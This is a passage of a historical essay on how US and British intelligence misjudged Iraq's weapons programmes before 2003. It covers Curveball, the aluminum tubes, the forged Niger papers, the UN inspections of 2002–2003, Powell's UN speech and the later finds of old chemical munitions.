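The tight tolerances were the best evidence against the rocket explanation, and they remained somewhat puzzling after the war. The ISG found that shortly before the invasion Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for the same rocket, so it may not have needed such precise ones. The investigators thought that Iraqi engineers were under pressure to make the rocket more accurate and, with no time to find out why it scattered, tightened the specifications in the hope that this would help.

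The Energy and State departments both dissented on the tubes, but they disagreed about whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Energy Department still thought it was, because Iraq was trying to buy magnets and balancing machines, had brought nuclear scientists back together, was active at suspect sites, and had reportedly looked for uranium in Africa. The WMD Commission considered this position weak. Nobody had shown that Iraq had obtained the equipment or wanted the magnets for nuclear work. The department's analyst later denied any political pressure but admitted that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding the program.

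INR alone rejected the nuclear judgment. It believed that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep the means to develop them, but it did not think the evidence showed a full program. It therefore refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. The ISG's findings later supported INR on the tubes, though even INR had suspected somewhat more nuclear activity than the ISG found.

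### Curveball

The claim about mobile biological plants came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American officials code-named Curveball. He was seeking asylum in Germany. The German intelligence service questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. It passed its notes to a branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, and that branch sent almost 100 reports based on them to the rest of the US government between January 2000 and September 2001. The branch did not try to find out whether he was telling the truth. Its officers told investigators that they were only a "conduit" and that checking his story was the analysts' job.

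Curveball said that Iraq had put biological production equipment on vehicles to avoid inspectors, and that one unit had begun work as early as 1997. His account was technically detailed and fit what analysts expected of a government that had hidden Al Hakam, its main biological weapons factory, for four years. UNSCOM had also found Iraqi documents that mentioned "mobile fermentation". In October 2001 analysts wrote that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. By September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, was telling senators that "we know" Iraq had mobile plants.

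Warnings about Curveball came throughout this period. In May 2000 an American official met him for a medical check and noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. By early 2001 his handlers were calling him "out of control". In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of people who invent information, though it was still inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite photographs also contradicted him by showing a wall across the route he said the trucks used at one site. Analysts set this problem aside, and some speculated that Iraq had built a temporary wall to deceive them.

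Around the time the agencies finished the estimate, a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. The chief's staff argued in December that nobody should rely on him. A CIA analyst argued just as strongly that Curveball's reports were sound, and she prevailed because she knew the case best. The division chief says he warned Tenet and Tenet's deputy before Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the UN in February 2003. Both men told the WMD Commission they remembered no such warning.

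Three other people had mentioned mobile plants, in one report each. One of them had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again in the October estimate. Another took back his story in 2003.

After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret work began there. He had claimed to be present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but according to travel records he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA did not question him until March 2004, when he could not explain the wall. It withdrew his reports two months later and concluded that he had probably lied to get asylum.

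### The Niger papers

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about Iraq and Niger, a West African country that mines uranium. According to one, Niger had agreed in July 2000 to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, which is partly processed uranium ore.

In February 2002, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador who knew Niger, to ask about the deal. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no contract with Iraq and would have known of one. He also recalled that an Iraqi delegation had asked in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, and that he had let the matter drop. His account made a sale seem less likely but left open the possibility that Iraq had been interested.

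The agencies mentioned the reports in the body of the estimate but left them out of the key judgments, and INR called the African claims "highly dubious". Iraq already had about 500 metric tons of yellowcake and slightly enriched uranium at Tuwaitha, where the IAEA checked it once a year. Yellowcake from Niger would have been useful mainly because inspectors would not have known about it, and Iraq would still have needed thousands of working centrifuges to enrich it for a bomb.

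On 9 October 2002, a few days after the agencies finished the NIE, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of what seemed to be the agreement. INR quickly warned that the papers might be false. The CIA did not examine them for months and meanwhile kept telling officials who asked that Iraq had been looking for uranium in Africa. In his State of the Union speech in January 2003, President Bush attributed the claim to the British government. When the IAEA received the papers, it saw at once that they were forgeries. They had wrong titles, false signatures and a reference to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew the three reports in April.

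The ISG later found evidence of only one offer of uranium to Iraq after 1991. It came from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, and the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi turned him down because of the sanctions.

### The tanker trucks

In the spring of 2002, analysts studying satellite photographs saw trucks moving material in and out of Iraqi ammunition depots. Some were tankers of a kind Iraq had regularly used with chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the 1991 war. At about 11 sites, the analysts also saw other things they associated with chemical weapons, such as unusual guards and freshly scraped soil.

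The analysts based their claim of renewed production on these trucks. They took the tankers as a sign that the cargo was chemical weapons, and the number of shipments as a sign that the army already had such weapons in its supply system. If it did, they reasoned, Iraq must have made more of them in the past year.

Each inference depended on the one before, but the agencies did not account for how the doubt accumulated. If each of the three had had an 80 percent chance of being right, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have had only about a 51 percent chance. The first inference was much less certain than that, because the same tankers could carry water or stand by in case of fire at an ordinary depot. After the war, US imagery analysts looked again at Al Musayyib, one of the most suspicious sites, and concluded that they had been watching conventional maintenance and supply.

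The rise in activity may not have happened either. Until 2000, American satellites photographed Iraq mainly to support pilots in the no-fly zones. The agencies more than doubled their coverage of suspected weapons programs in 2001 and 2002, and expanded it again in March 2002, when analysts began to notice more shipments. The satellites had not regularly photographed Al Musayyib before then, so nobody knew how many trucks normally visited it. Many of the analysts did not know that coverage had increased and assumed the Iraqis had become busier.

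The analysts had other evidence of chemical weapons production, but it was poor. They rated none of their human sources as highly reliable. One defector claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts dismissed this as absurd but accepted what he said about VX. Another source described a factory that made castor oil for sarin. Castor beans yield the poison ricin and are not used to make sarin, so analysts decided he must have meant that the factory could make both. Some chemical weapons specialists doubted that Iraq had a large stockpile, but they put their doubts aside because they believed Curveball's account of a secret biological program.

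The agencies based the figure of 100 to 500 metric tons on unaccounted-for material, which they treated as a stockpile, rather than on the photographs. The lower number was the top of their 1999 range, which they had calculated from gaps in Iraq's accounts and from what Iraq could have made with missing ingredients. The upper number reflected the size of Iraq's stocks before 1991 and how much agent it could deliver.

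### How a hypothesis became a presumption

The WMD Commission traced all these mistakes to the way analysts had come to think about Iraq. Analysts started from the hypothesis that Iraq probably still had some banned weapons and wanted more, since it had used chemical weapons, had hidden its programs before and after the 1991 war, and had never fully accounted for its weapons. The commission considered this hypothesis reasonable, but after 1998 the agencies received little new information that could test it. Analysts repeated it from one paper to the next and gradually stopped considering that it might be wrong.

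Analysts then reversed the burden of proof and looked for evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. Almost nothing could have satisfied them, since an empty building in one place does not rule out anthrax in another. Resolution 687 had put the same burden on Iraq, which made some sense as a term of the ceasefire, because Iraq knew what it had done and the inspectors did not. But intelligence analysts are supposed to estimate what is likely, and they could not infer that Iraq had resumed making nerve gas just from its failure to prove that it had disarmed.

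When contrary evidence did appear, many analysts took it as a sign of deception. The Army's rocket specialists called Iraq's explanation of the tubes "a poorly disguised cover story". The CIA suggested that Iraq might have got the explanation from press reports about the American dispute over the tubes. In a memo to a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM" indicated that Iraq had hidden its mobile plants well.

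Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, so analysts could not take its word. But if they would have believed in the mobile plants whether or not inspectors found one, the searches could not test that belief. Iraq's account of the tubes could not test the nuclear explanation either, because an admission would have confirmed it and analysts thought the denial supported it too. The underestimate of 1990 had made them especially afraid of being fooled again, and they had no comparable memory of the harm an overestimate could do.

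The presumption also affected what information the agencies gathered. Before the war, several people told American intelligence officers that Iraq had no banned weapons. The officers tended to regard this as disinformation, and some did not pursue sources with unwelcome views. They were often asked for information that would support what the analysts already thought. The reports that reached the analysts were therefore more one-sided than the available evidence.

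In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons to escape the sanctions. The senior intelligence officer for the Middle East told the commission that it would have been very hard to publish such an idea, even as an exercise in arguing the other side. The agencies had considered how much sanctions threatened Saddam. In a 1993 paper they called sanctions his "Achilles' heel", but they assumed that he would not fully comply with the UN's demands.

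### What reached the president and the public

Some of the doubt was already missing from the classified estimate. The agencies called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that the machines he described could work, but a reader who did not know this would have thought that somebody had checked the man himself. They attributed the mobile plants to several sources without explaining that one of them had supplied nearly all the reports. They based their claim that Saddam was personally interested in the tubes on a single report from a foreign service, and two CIA officers at the meeting disagreed about what the foreign official had said.

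President Bush also received the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles with headlines that his intelligence advisers presented each morning. The commission found that these articles conveyed little doubt. They were also frequent, and ten articles on mobile plants could seem to confirm one another when all their information came from the same man.

A week before Congress voted on the use of force, the agencies published a different document for the public, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). In the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared it with the declassified parts of the secret estimate and found that the words "we judge" or "we assess" were missing from five key findings in the public version. For example, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents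 became "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents."

The CIA also left out of the public version the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information. In the secret version, the agencies had judged that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's weapons work because of its efforts to hide the rest, which was at least partly a statement about the limits of American knowledge. The CIA presented the hidden work to the public as a fact: "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts."

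The public version had no list of confidence levels, and it referred to what "most analysts" believed without revealing that the Energy Department, INR and the Air Force had dissented. The agencies added a warning that Iraq might use biological weapons against the American homeland, but left out their judgment that Saddam seemed, for the time being, to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States and would probably try one only if he feared for his regime's survival. That judgment was highly relevant to a vote on whether to attack him. Tenet released the substance of it in a letter to the Senate a few days before the vote, after senators had pressed him for it.

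At least one change made Iraq look less dangerous. Mathews and Miller note that the public version also omitted a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. Some cuts may have protected secret sources, but protecting sources did not require removing "we judge".

### Britain's dossier

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier also included the claim about African uranium and a claim that Iraq could deploy such weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The 45-minute claim became famous, but the dossier did not make clear that it referred to short-range battlefield weapons.

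Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had been more careful in private. It noted, for example, that it had no definitive intelligence linking the aluminum tubes to a nuclear program.

The Butler Review, an official inquiry led by the former civil servant Robin Butler (no connection with UNSCOM's Richard Butler), reported in July 2004. It mainly criticized the dossier for leaving out the committee's warnings about how thin the intelligence was, which would have led readers to think the evidence fuller and firmer than it was. The review found that the dossier's judgments went to the outer limits of what the intelligence could support, but not beyond them. It also found that fear of repeating earlier underestimates had pushed analysts toward the worst case. It defended the statement that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, because Britain's intelligence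 about an attempt to buy it did not come from the forged papers. The review did not claim that Iraq had succeeded.

### Missiles and drones

The agencies did better on missiles, correctly judging that Iraq was deploying ballistic missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit of 150 kilometers. They got some details wrong, and thought one missile might reach 300 kilometers because they had misidentified it and overestimated its engine. The WMD Commission suggested that they did better here because missiles, unlike Saddam's intentions, could be measured from outside the country.

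The agencies also wrongly thought that Iraq was hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. The commission was not especially troubled by this mistake, because the agencies had said plainly in the estimate that they were relying on gaps in Iraq's accounts, so readers could judge how much those gaps proved.

The agencies were right that Iraq had small drones capable of spreading biological agents, but most agencies wrongly thought the drones were probably meant for that. Air Force intelligence, which knew the most about such aircraft, thought they were mainly for reconnaissance, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed.

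The fear that the drones might attack the United States came from an Iraqi buyer's order for autopilots and mapping software that covered only the United States. The buyer said he had included the software by mistake, and a CIA analyst found that the seller's website had offered it with the autopilots. Tenet learned of these doubts just after the agencies' leaders had met to approve the estimate. He kept the statement that the order "strongly suggests" an interest in American targets, and Bush referred to the danger in a speech on 7 October. By March 2003 the CIA was telling policymakers that the order might have been an accident.

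### Whether suspicion was reasonable

The agencies' basic suspicion was defensible. Iraq's record gave grounds for it, and intelligence services in other countries also thought Saddam still had banned weapons. Stuart Cohen, acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council when it produced the estimate, later reviewed it line by line. He maintained that the agencies had been "on solid ground" in how they reached their judgments, in a statement reproduced by ProCon, a website that collects arguments on public issues.

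The WMD Commission accepted part of this defense. It did not blame analysts for suspecting that Iraq had kept some weapons, and it called the belief that Iraq could still make chemical weapons "the only sensible conclusion, given the evidence". But it blamed them for claiming to have confirmation. They could have discovered before the war that the tubes fitted Iraq's rockets, that Curveball was unreliable and that the Niger papers were forgeries. The commission thought they "should have been less wrong" and, above all, more honest about what they did not know.

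This answer holds up well even allowing for hindsight, because the Energy Department, INR and some of the CIA's own officers had raised the main objections at the time. The agencies had also written more careful estimates only two years earlier. If they had kept to that wording, they would still have told Congress that Iraq probably had some chemical weapons, which was wrong. But they would have had little basis for saying that Iraq had resumed production or was rebuilding its nuclear program.

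Better spying might not have corrected the remaining error. Duelfer told the commission that probably only six or seven senior officials had known of Saddam's decision to halt the programs. Saddam waited until December 2002 to tell his senior military leaders that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and some of them did not believe him.

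## November 2002 to March 2003: inspectors returned and found no arsenal

By the time Saddam told his generals that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, UN inspectors were already back in the country. He had refused to admit UNMOVIC for nearly three years, but gave way in September 2002 after appeals from UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and Arab governments and under the threat of an American attack. On 8 November all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 1441, which set new terms for the inspections.

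The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament duties and offered it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had thirty days to declare all its weapons programs. It had to give inspectors immediate access to every site, including Saddam's palaces, and let them question people in private, in Iraq or abroad. A false declaration combined with a failure to cooperate would count as a further breach.

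Iraq's cooperation had to be immediate, unconditional and active. Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Council on 27 January that "active" cooperation meant giving inspectors access and also presenting either any remaining banned items for destruction or credible evidence that there were none. Iraq could present neither, because it had destroyed its weapons in secret and kept few records.

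Iraq submitted its declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December. It contained useful new material on missiles and biotechnology since 1998, but most of it was a reprint of older papers, and it answered none of the questions that Celso Amorim's panel had left open in 1999. Iraq had given that panel a document acknowledging that it had imported some 650 kilograms of bacterial growth medium, enough for about 5,000 liters of concentrated anthrax. It now resubmitted the document without the table showing this import, and with the pages renumbered. Blix thought the omission was deliberate. He was probably right, since Iraq had almost certainly made more anthrax than it admitted.

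### What the search turned up

Inspections resumed on 27 November. UNMOVIC soon had about 100 inspectors in Iraq, with eight helicopters and a laboratory in Baghdad. By 27 January it had carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites, and by mid-February more than 400 at more than 300 sites. The inspectors visited factories, army camps, universities, farms, private homes and presidential sites without notice. *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003) said that Iraq had almost always let them in promptly, and reported no convincing evidence that it knew they were coming. By then UNMOVIC had screened three-quarters of its chemical and biological samples, and the results agreed with Iraq's declarations.

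The inspectors found very little. In January a team discovered twelve empty 122-millimeter chemical rocket warheads in a bunker at a depot southwest of Baghdad. The bunker was fairly new, so someone must have moved them there within the past few years. Iraq said it had overlooked them in 1991, and soon reported four more at another depot. Blix told the Council that this could be true, but that the warheads could also be "the tip of a submerged iceberg", because several thousand chemical rockets were unaccounted for. The ISG later found a few more old munitions but no large hidden stockpile.

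Inspectors also found a laboratory quantity of an ingredient for mustard gas. A tip from an intelligence service led them to some 3,000 pages of documents in a scientist's home, many about enriching uranium with lasers. Iraq said that researchers sometimes took papers home. Blix suspected that Iraq was hiding documents in private houses, and Hussein Kamil had told UNSCOM in 1995 that staff had taken papers home on orders. But the documents in the scientist's home described old work the IAEA already knew about.

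The most serious violation involved missiles that Iraq had declared itself. The Al Samud II had flown as far as 183 kilometers in tests, 33 more than the limit. Iraq had also built it wider than UNSCOM allowed and had illegally imported 380 engines that it could use in the missile. Iraqi officials argued that the finished version would stay within the limit, but in February a panel of international experts unanimously rejected this claim. Blix ordered the missiles destroyed and set a deadline. Iraq started on time, and by 7 March it had destroyed 34 under supervision. Blix told the Council that this was substantial disarmament.

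### Claims the inspectors disproved

Unlike American analysts, the IAEA could ask Iraqi engineers for their files on the aluminum tubes. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, presented the results on 7 March at the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003). Iraq had handed over rocket designs, purchasing records, samples and committee minutes, which explained the tubes' puzzling tolerances. Engineers had first set the tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies worked badly, and successive committees changed the specifications over the years. ElBaradei concluded that Iraq had probably not wanted the tubes for centrifuges, and that it was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

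Inspectors also traced magnets that the US Energy Department had counted as evidence of a nuclear program. Iraq had used them in missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones, and none of the magnets it had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge. ElBaradei kept the question of the magnets open because Iraqi engineers probably knew how to make suitable ones.

The IAEA also told the Council that the Niger papers were not authentic, after comparing them with correspondence from Niger's government. Four days later, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) said that the agency did not dispute the IAEA's finding and that the United States had expressed doubts about the papers when it gave them to the IAEA.

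By then the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. ElBaradei said the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. Most of the country's industry had decayed since the 1980s as foreign support and skilled workers left, which would have made the program harder to restart.

UNMOVIC inspected the site near Baghdad where Curveball, the Iraqi engineer, had said that trucks carried biological production equipment. Inspectors found nothing there to support his story, and the WMD Commission later wrote that the wall across the trucks' supposed route was permanent. Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq's missing WMD, written at the time* notes that these inspections discredited him in February 2003, though the public learned this only from the commission's report two years later. Elsewhere, inspectors saw mobile food-testing laboratories,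 mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no mobile weapons plants. They also checked for underground factories, in some places with ground-penetrating radar, and found none.

### Powell's speech

Secretary of State Colin Powell had presented the American case to the Council on 5 February. Much of it was about concealment, and the White House posted the transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (Powell, 2003), under the heading "Denial and Deception". He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described what informants had reported. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, he said a missile brigade had spread launchers and biological warheads across western Iraq, and that most of the launchers were to move every one to four weeks to escape detection, but the ISG found no such warheads.

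One of the recordings was of two commanders in the Republican Guard's 2nd Corps. PBS (2003) reported that a senior officer seemed to order the expression "nerve agents" removed from wireless communications. Powell told the Council that the officer feared someone was listening, and that the conversation confirmed that Iraq had nerve agents.

Captured Iraqi records support a different explanation. The American military historian Kevin Woods and four colleagues spent two years studying them and interviewing former officials for *The Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). According to Dupuis's summary of their findings in *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, Saddam ordered his officers in late 2002 to cooperate fully with the inspectors, to deny President Bush an excuse for war. Units then tried to remove the last traces of weapons they had once had, and American analysts mistook this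 for an attempt to hide weapons they still had. *Saddam's Delusions*, a shorter account of the same research, mentions another order from this period, to search a headquarters camp for chemical agents and write a report.

The intercept was weak evidence by itself because its words fit either explanation. An officer whose unit had nerve agents would not want them mentioned on the radio, but one whose unit had none might want an old phrase taken out of the radio operators' instructions before an inspector saw it and asked where the agents were. The intercept sounded damning because Powell and his analysts already believed that Iraq had the agents.

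Other evidence could have helped tell the two apart. The instructions might have shown whether the phrase was left over from the 1980s or still in use. If the corps had nerve agents, inspectors arriving unannounced at its depots might have found protective equipment, special guards or chemical traces. The order to search the camp was also a clue, because commanders who knew where their chemical weapons were would have had little need to look for them. None of this would have been conclusive, since a clean depot could mean that the shells had been moved. Still, the United States could have given UNMOVIC the recording and asked it to follow up. That would have risked exposing an intelligence source, but Powell exposed the same source when he played the tape in public.

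Even if the innocent explanation is correct, Iraq was not doing what the Security Council had asked. Blix wanted documents about the old programs, and these officers were deleting references to them. Some Iraqi officers still thought, as in 1991, that they could satisfy inspectors by leaving them nothing to find.

Blix publicly questioned another part of the speech nine days later. Powell had shown photographs of a munitions depot where analysts had identified decontamination trucks, and suggested that Iraq had cleaned it up before an inspection. Blix pointed out that Iraq had declared the site and would have expected inspectors there, and that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart. He said the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. Iraq also moved munitions to protect them from American bombing. Woods and his colleagues describe one of many such moves, an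 army plan of 14 March to scatter conventional ammunition from the Najaf arsenal among more than 59 military schools and training areas.

Powell's speech persuaded many people that Iraq was hiding something, but fewer that it was an urgent danger. Cirincione (2003) wrote the same day, in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat*, that most nations had heard no new evidence serious enough to justify an invasion. RFE/RL (2003) reported that the speech deepened unease in the Council, but that key members still wanted more inspections.

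### Iraq's late attempts to prove destruction

In January, Blix said Iraq appeared not to have genuinely accepted disarmament, "not even today", and contrasted it with South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons voluntarily and welcomed inspectors. Iraq was refusing to guarantee the safety of UNMOVIC's U-2 surveillance plane unless its conditions were met, and had accused inspectors of spying. All eleven people UNMOVIC had asked for private interviews would talk only with an Iraqi official present or at Iraq's own monitoring office.

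Iraq began to offer more soon afterward. It dropped its conditions for U-2 flights and appointed a commission to search for documents. General Amir Rashid, the former oil minister who had led Ekéus to the chicken farm in 1995, headed the commission. Iraq also listed 83 people who had taken part in the secret destruction of chemical weapons in 1991. By 7 March, ten of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked to interview privately had agreed to its terms, seven of them in the week before.

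The most promising effort was at the firing range where Iraq said it had destroyed its biological bombs. The Iraqis started digging it up again and soon found eight complete bombs, two of them still filled with liquid, along with fragments of others. *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (Blix, 2003) said that the dig might at best show how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there. UNMOVIC would still have to find out how many Iraq had made, and Iraq's figures for that had changed over the years.

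Iraq also proposed testing the soil to measure how much anthrax, and how much of a chemical used to make VX, it had poured away in 1991. UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could work this out from what remained in the ground after twelve years. Even an exact figure for the anthrax at the dump would not have shown whether Iraq had any left, because nobody outside Iraq knew how much it had produced. An accurate test might have made Iraq look worse, because its scientists had secretly dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces instead.

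Blix thought that if Iraq could name so many of the people involved in the destruction, it must also have records of the quantities. This was reasonable, but officials could have collected the names by asking around, and a man who had helped blow up shells in 1991 would not necessarily know how many there were.

On 7 March Blix told the Council that Iraq's recent steps were active, "or even proactive", but that, coming after three or four months, they could not count as immediate cooperation. He welcomed them and said their value would depend on how many questions they settled. ElBaradei was more positive about Iraq's recent cooperation, but he reported that Iraq had bought many goods in breach of sanctions and that scientists had at first insisted on taping their interviews and keeping the tapes.

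Neither Blix nor ElBaradei claimed that Iraq had proved its innocence. Blix said in January that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none. In February he said that many governments' intelligence agencies were convinced the weapons existed, but that inspectors could report only on evidence they could examine themselves.

### Why the United States and Britain would not wait

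At the same meeting, Powell argued that the main question was whether Iraq's leaders had decided to disarm, not how many inspectors there were or how much time they had. He thought that if the leaders had made that decision, they would be flooding the inspectors with information. He called the morning's reports "a catalogue of non-cooperation". He said Iraq had taken its recent steps only under threat of force and had made similar promises in 1998 before cooperation collapsed.

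Powell also responded to ElBaradei, saying that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from wrongly concluding that Iraq had no nuclear program. He added that experts in a European country where Iraq had tried to buy tubes thought the specifications were too exact for unguided rockets.

Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, argued that nothing had changed except the pressure on Saddam. He said Iraq had declared 131 of the missile engines but imported 380, and that other governments had known nothing about them until the Council passed Resolution 1441. He also said Iraqi officials had threatened every scientist who gave a private interview and told them that hidden microphones would record the conversation. In his view, inspections without a firm end date would not disarm Iraq unless it cooperated fully. Spain's foreign minister, Ana Palacio, said inspectors might deal with missiles and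 nuclear material without a government's help, but could not deal with chemical and biological weapons that way.

Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, drew the opposite conclusion. Iraq was destroying missiles because Blix had set a deadline, so Fischer wanted the inspectors to set deadlines for the other open questions too. France, Russia and Germany had already proposed a tougher inspection program along these lines.

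The United States, Britain and Spain wanted the Council to set a deadline for Iraq instead. Their draft resolution, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, would have declared that Iraq had missed its final opportunity unless the Council decided by 17 March that Iraq was cooperating fully and "yielding possession" of all its banned weapons. Iraq had no such weapons apart from missiles and a few forgotten shells.

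The three countries dropped the draft without a vote because they could not get enough support. Late on 16 March, the US government advised the IAEA to pull its inspectors out of Baghdad and gave UNMOVIC similar advice. Blix recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003) that the inspectors left on 18 March with help from the Iraqi authorities. The next day, he presented UNMOVIC's plan for the remaining work to the Council, and the war began.

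### Whether more time would have changed the conclusion

Blix estimated on 7 March that resolving the main disarmament questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", even with active Iraqi help and continued pressure. Monitoring would then go on indefinitely.

A few more months of inspections would probably have settled the nuclear question for most governments. ElBaradei expected to give the Council a thorough assessment soon, and the best-known claims had already failed. Powell's comparison with 1991 was a fair warning, but the IAEA was in a much stronger position in 2003. Before the 1991 war it had mostly checked the nuclear material Iraq declared. It now had twelve years of knowledge about the program and its people, and the right to go anywhere in Iraq.

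Inspectors could also have made further progress on chemical and biological weapons. The digging that began in February 2003 eventually accounted for most of the biological bombs whose destruction UNSCOM could not verify. More visits to depots and factories would have made it harder to believe the American estimate that Iraq had resumed production and held hundreds of tons of chemical agent, since production on that scale needs plants, ingredients and workers.

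Even if inspections had continued into the summer of 2003, the inspectors could not have accounted for everything. They could not measure how much anthrax Iraq had made or trace every ingredient for VX, and the air force document that suggested 6,500 bombs were missing would have remained just as ambiguous. The scientists who had dumped anthrax near the palace kept quiet for months after Saddam fell, so they would have been very unlikely to speak while he was still in power. Blix would therefore most likely have repeated what he reported in February, that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction but that large quantities were still unaccounted for.

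That would probably have been enough for France, Germany and Russia to continue with monitoring, but it would probably not have satisfied Washington. Powell wanted proof that Saddam had decided to disarm, which finding nothing at another hundred sites would not have provided. He also discounted anything Iraq did under pressure, although Iraq had rarely cooperated without it.

The strongest practical objection to waiting was that the pressure on Iraq might not last. Palacio said there were 300,000 soldiers in the region, and Blix thought that outside pressure might explain why Iraq was cooperating better than it had with UNSCOM. The United States could not keep such a force ready indefinitely, and if the troops withdrew, Iraq might have obstructed the inspectors again. This was a good reason to limit the inspections to some number of months, but not to give Iraq only the ten days left before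 the draft resolution's deadline.

Delay might have mattered more in Britain, where Blair needed a vote in Parliament and won it on 18 March despite a large revolt in his own party. If he had asked for that vote in the autumn, the IAEA would probably have already ruled out a nuclear program, and inspectors would have found nothing to support his claim that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

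## Since 2003: the search, the inquiries and the belief that remained

American troops began looking for Iraq's weapons during the invasion. An Army unit, the 75th Exploitation Task Force, worked through a list of suspect sites and found no weapons of mass destruction. In April and May 2003 Kurdish and American forces came across two trailers that resembled the mobile biological plants Curveball had described. On 29 May President Bush told a Polish television interviewer, "We found the weapons of mass destruction." The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann wrote in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) that the trailers were for making gas to fill weather balloons.

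The ISG took over the search that summer. David Kay, its first leader, had believed in the weapons before the war. In October he told Congress that his team had found dozens of "program activities" related to such weapons, but no stockpiles. He resigned in January 2004 and told Reuters that he did not think the stockpiles had existed. On 28 January he told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We were almost all wrong." He still could not account for some anthrax that Iraq had made before 1991, but the ISG had found no evidence that Iraq had produced banned weapons since then.

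Charles Duelfer's final report that autumn confirmed Kay's account. The Iraq Inquiry notes that Duelfer still saw a small possibility that some weapons remained. In an addendum of March 2005, he addressed a popular theory that Saddam had sent his weapons to Syria before the war. He judged an official transfer unlikely but could not rule out smaller, unofficial shipments, because the violence in Iraq had cut his investigation short.

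President Bush accepted in October 2004 that Iraq had not had the weapons, but said Saddam had kept the knowledge, means and intent to make them. The public case for the war thus moved from an alleged stockpile to capability and intent, which are much harder to disprove.

### The old shells

Iraq had lost track of some of the chemical munitions it made before 1991, so troops kept coming across them. In May 2004 insurgents in Baghdad rigged an artillery shell as a roadside bomb, apparently without knowing that it held sarin. Two American soldiers needed treatment for mild exposure. The ISG had collected 53 old chemical munitions by the time it finished its work.

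In June 2006 two Republicans in Congress, Senator Rick Santorum and Representative Peter Hoekstra, released part of an Army intelligence report that put the number of munitions found at about 500. "We have found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq," Santorum said. Defense officials replied that the munitions were degraded, dated from before 1991 and were not the weapons the United States had gone to war over.

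The military kept most of the later finds secret. In October 2014 C. J. Chivers reported in the *New York Times* that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011. The largest find was more than 2,400 rockets at a former Republican Guard compound at Taji, north of Baghdad. The munitions had wounded American or Iraqi personnel at least six times. The Pentagon then acknowledged that more than 600 service members had reported possible exposure.

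Every munition that Chivers described dated from before 1991, so none was evidence that Iraq was making chemical weapons again, as the agencies had claimed. Most no longer worked as designed, and investigators found no sign that Saddam's government was holding them in reserve. Some Americans still took these reports as proof that Bush had been right.

The amount of agent was also much smaller than the 100 to 500 tons in the October 2002 estimate. Most of the munitions troops found were rockets and artillery shells, which hold only several kilograms each, so 5,000 of them would have contained a few tens of tons when new. That is within the agencies' more cautious 1999 estimate of 10 to 100 tons, but some of the munitions were empty, and the sarin in others had decayed.

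The finds do show that Iraq's accounts were wrong. Iraq had said that about 500 filled munitions were missing. That figure is not directly comparable with the 5,000 found, which included empty munitions and some from Muthanna, an old production site where the UN had sealed weapons in bunkers. Even so, thousands of chemical munitions remained in Iraq in places that its government may not have known about, and UN inspectors had been right to leave their files open.

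### Whether politics distorted the analysis

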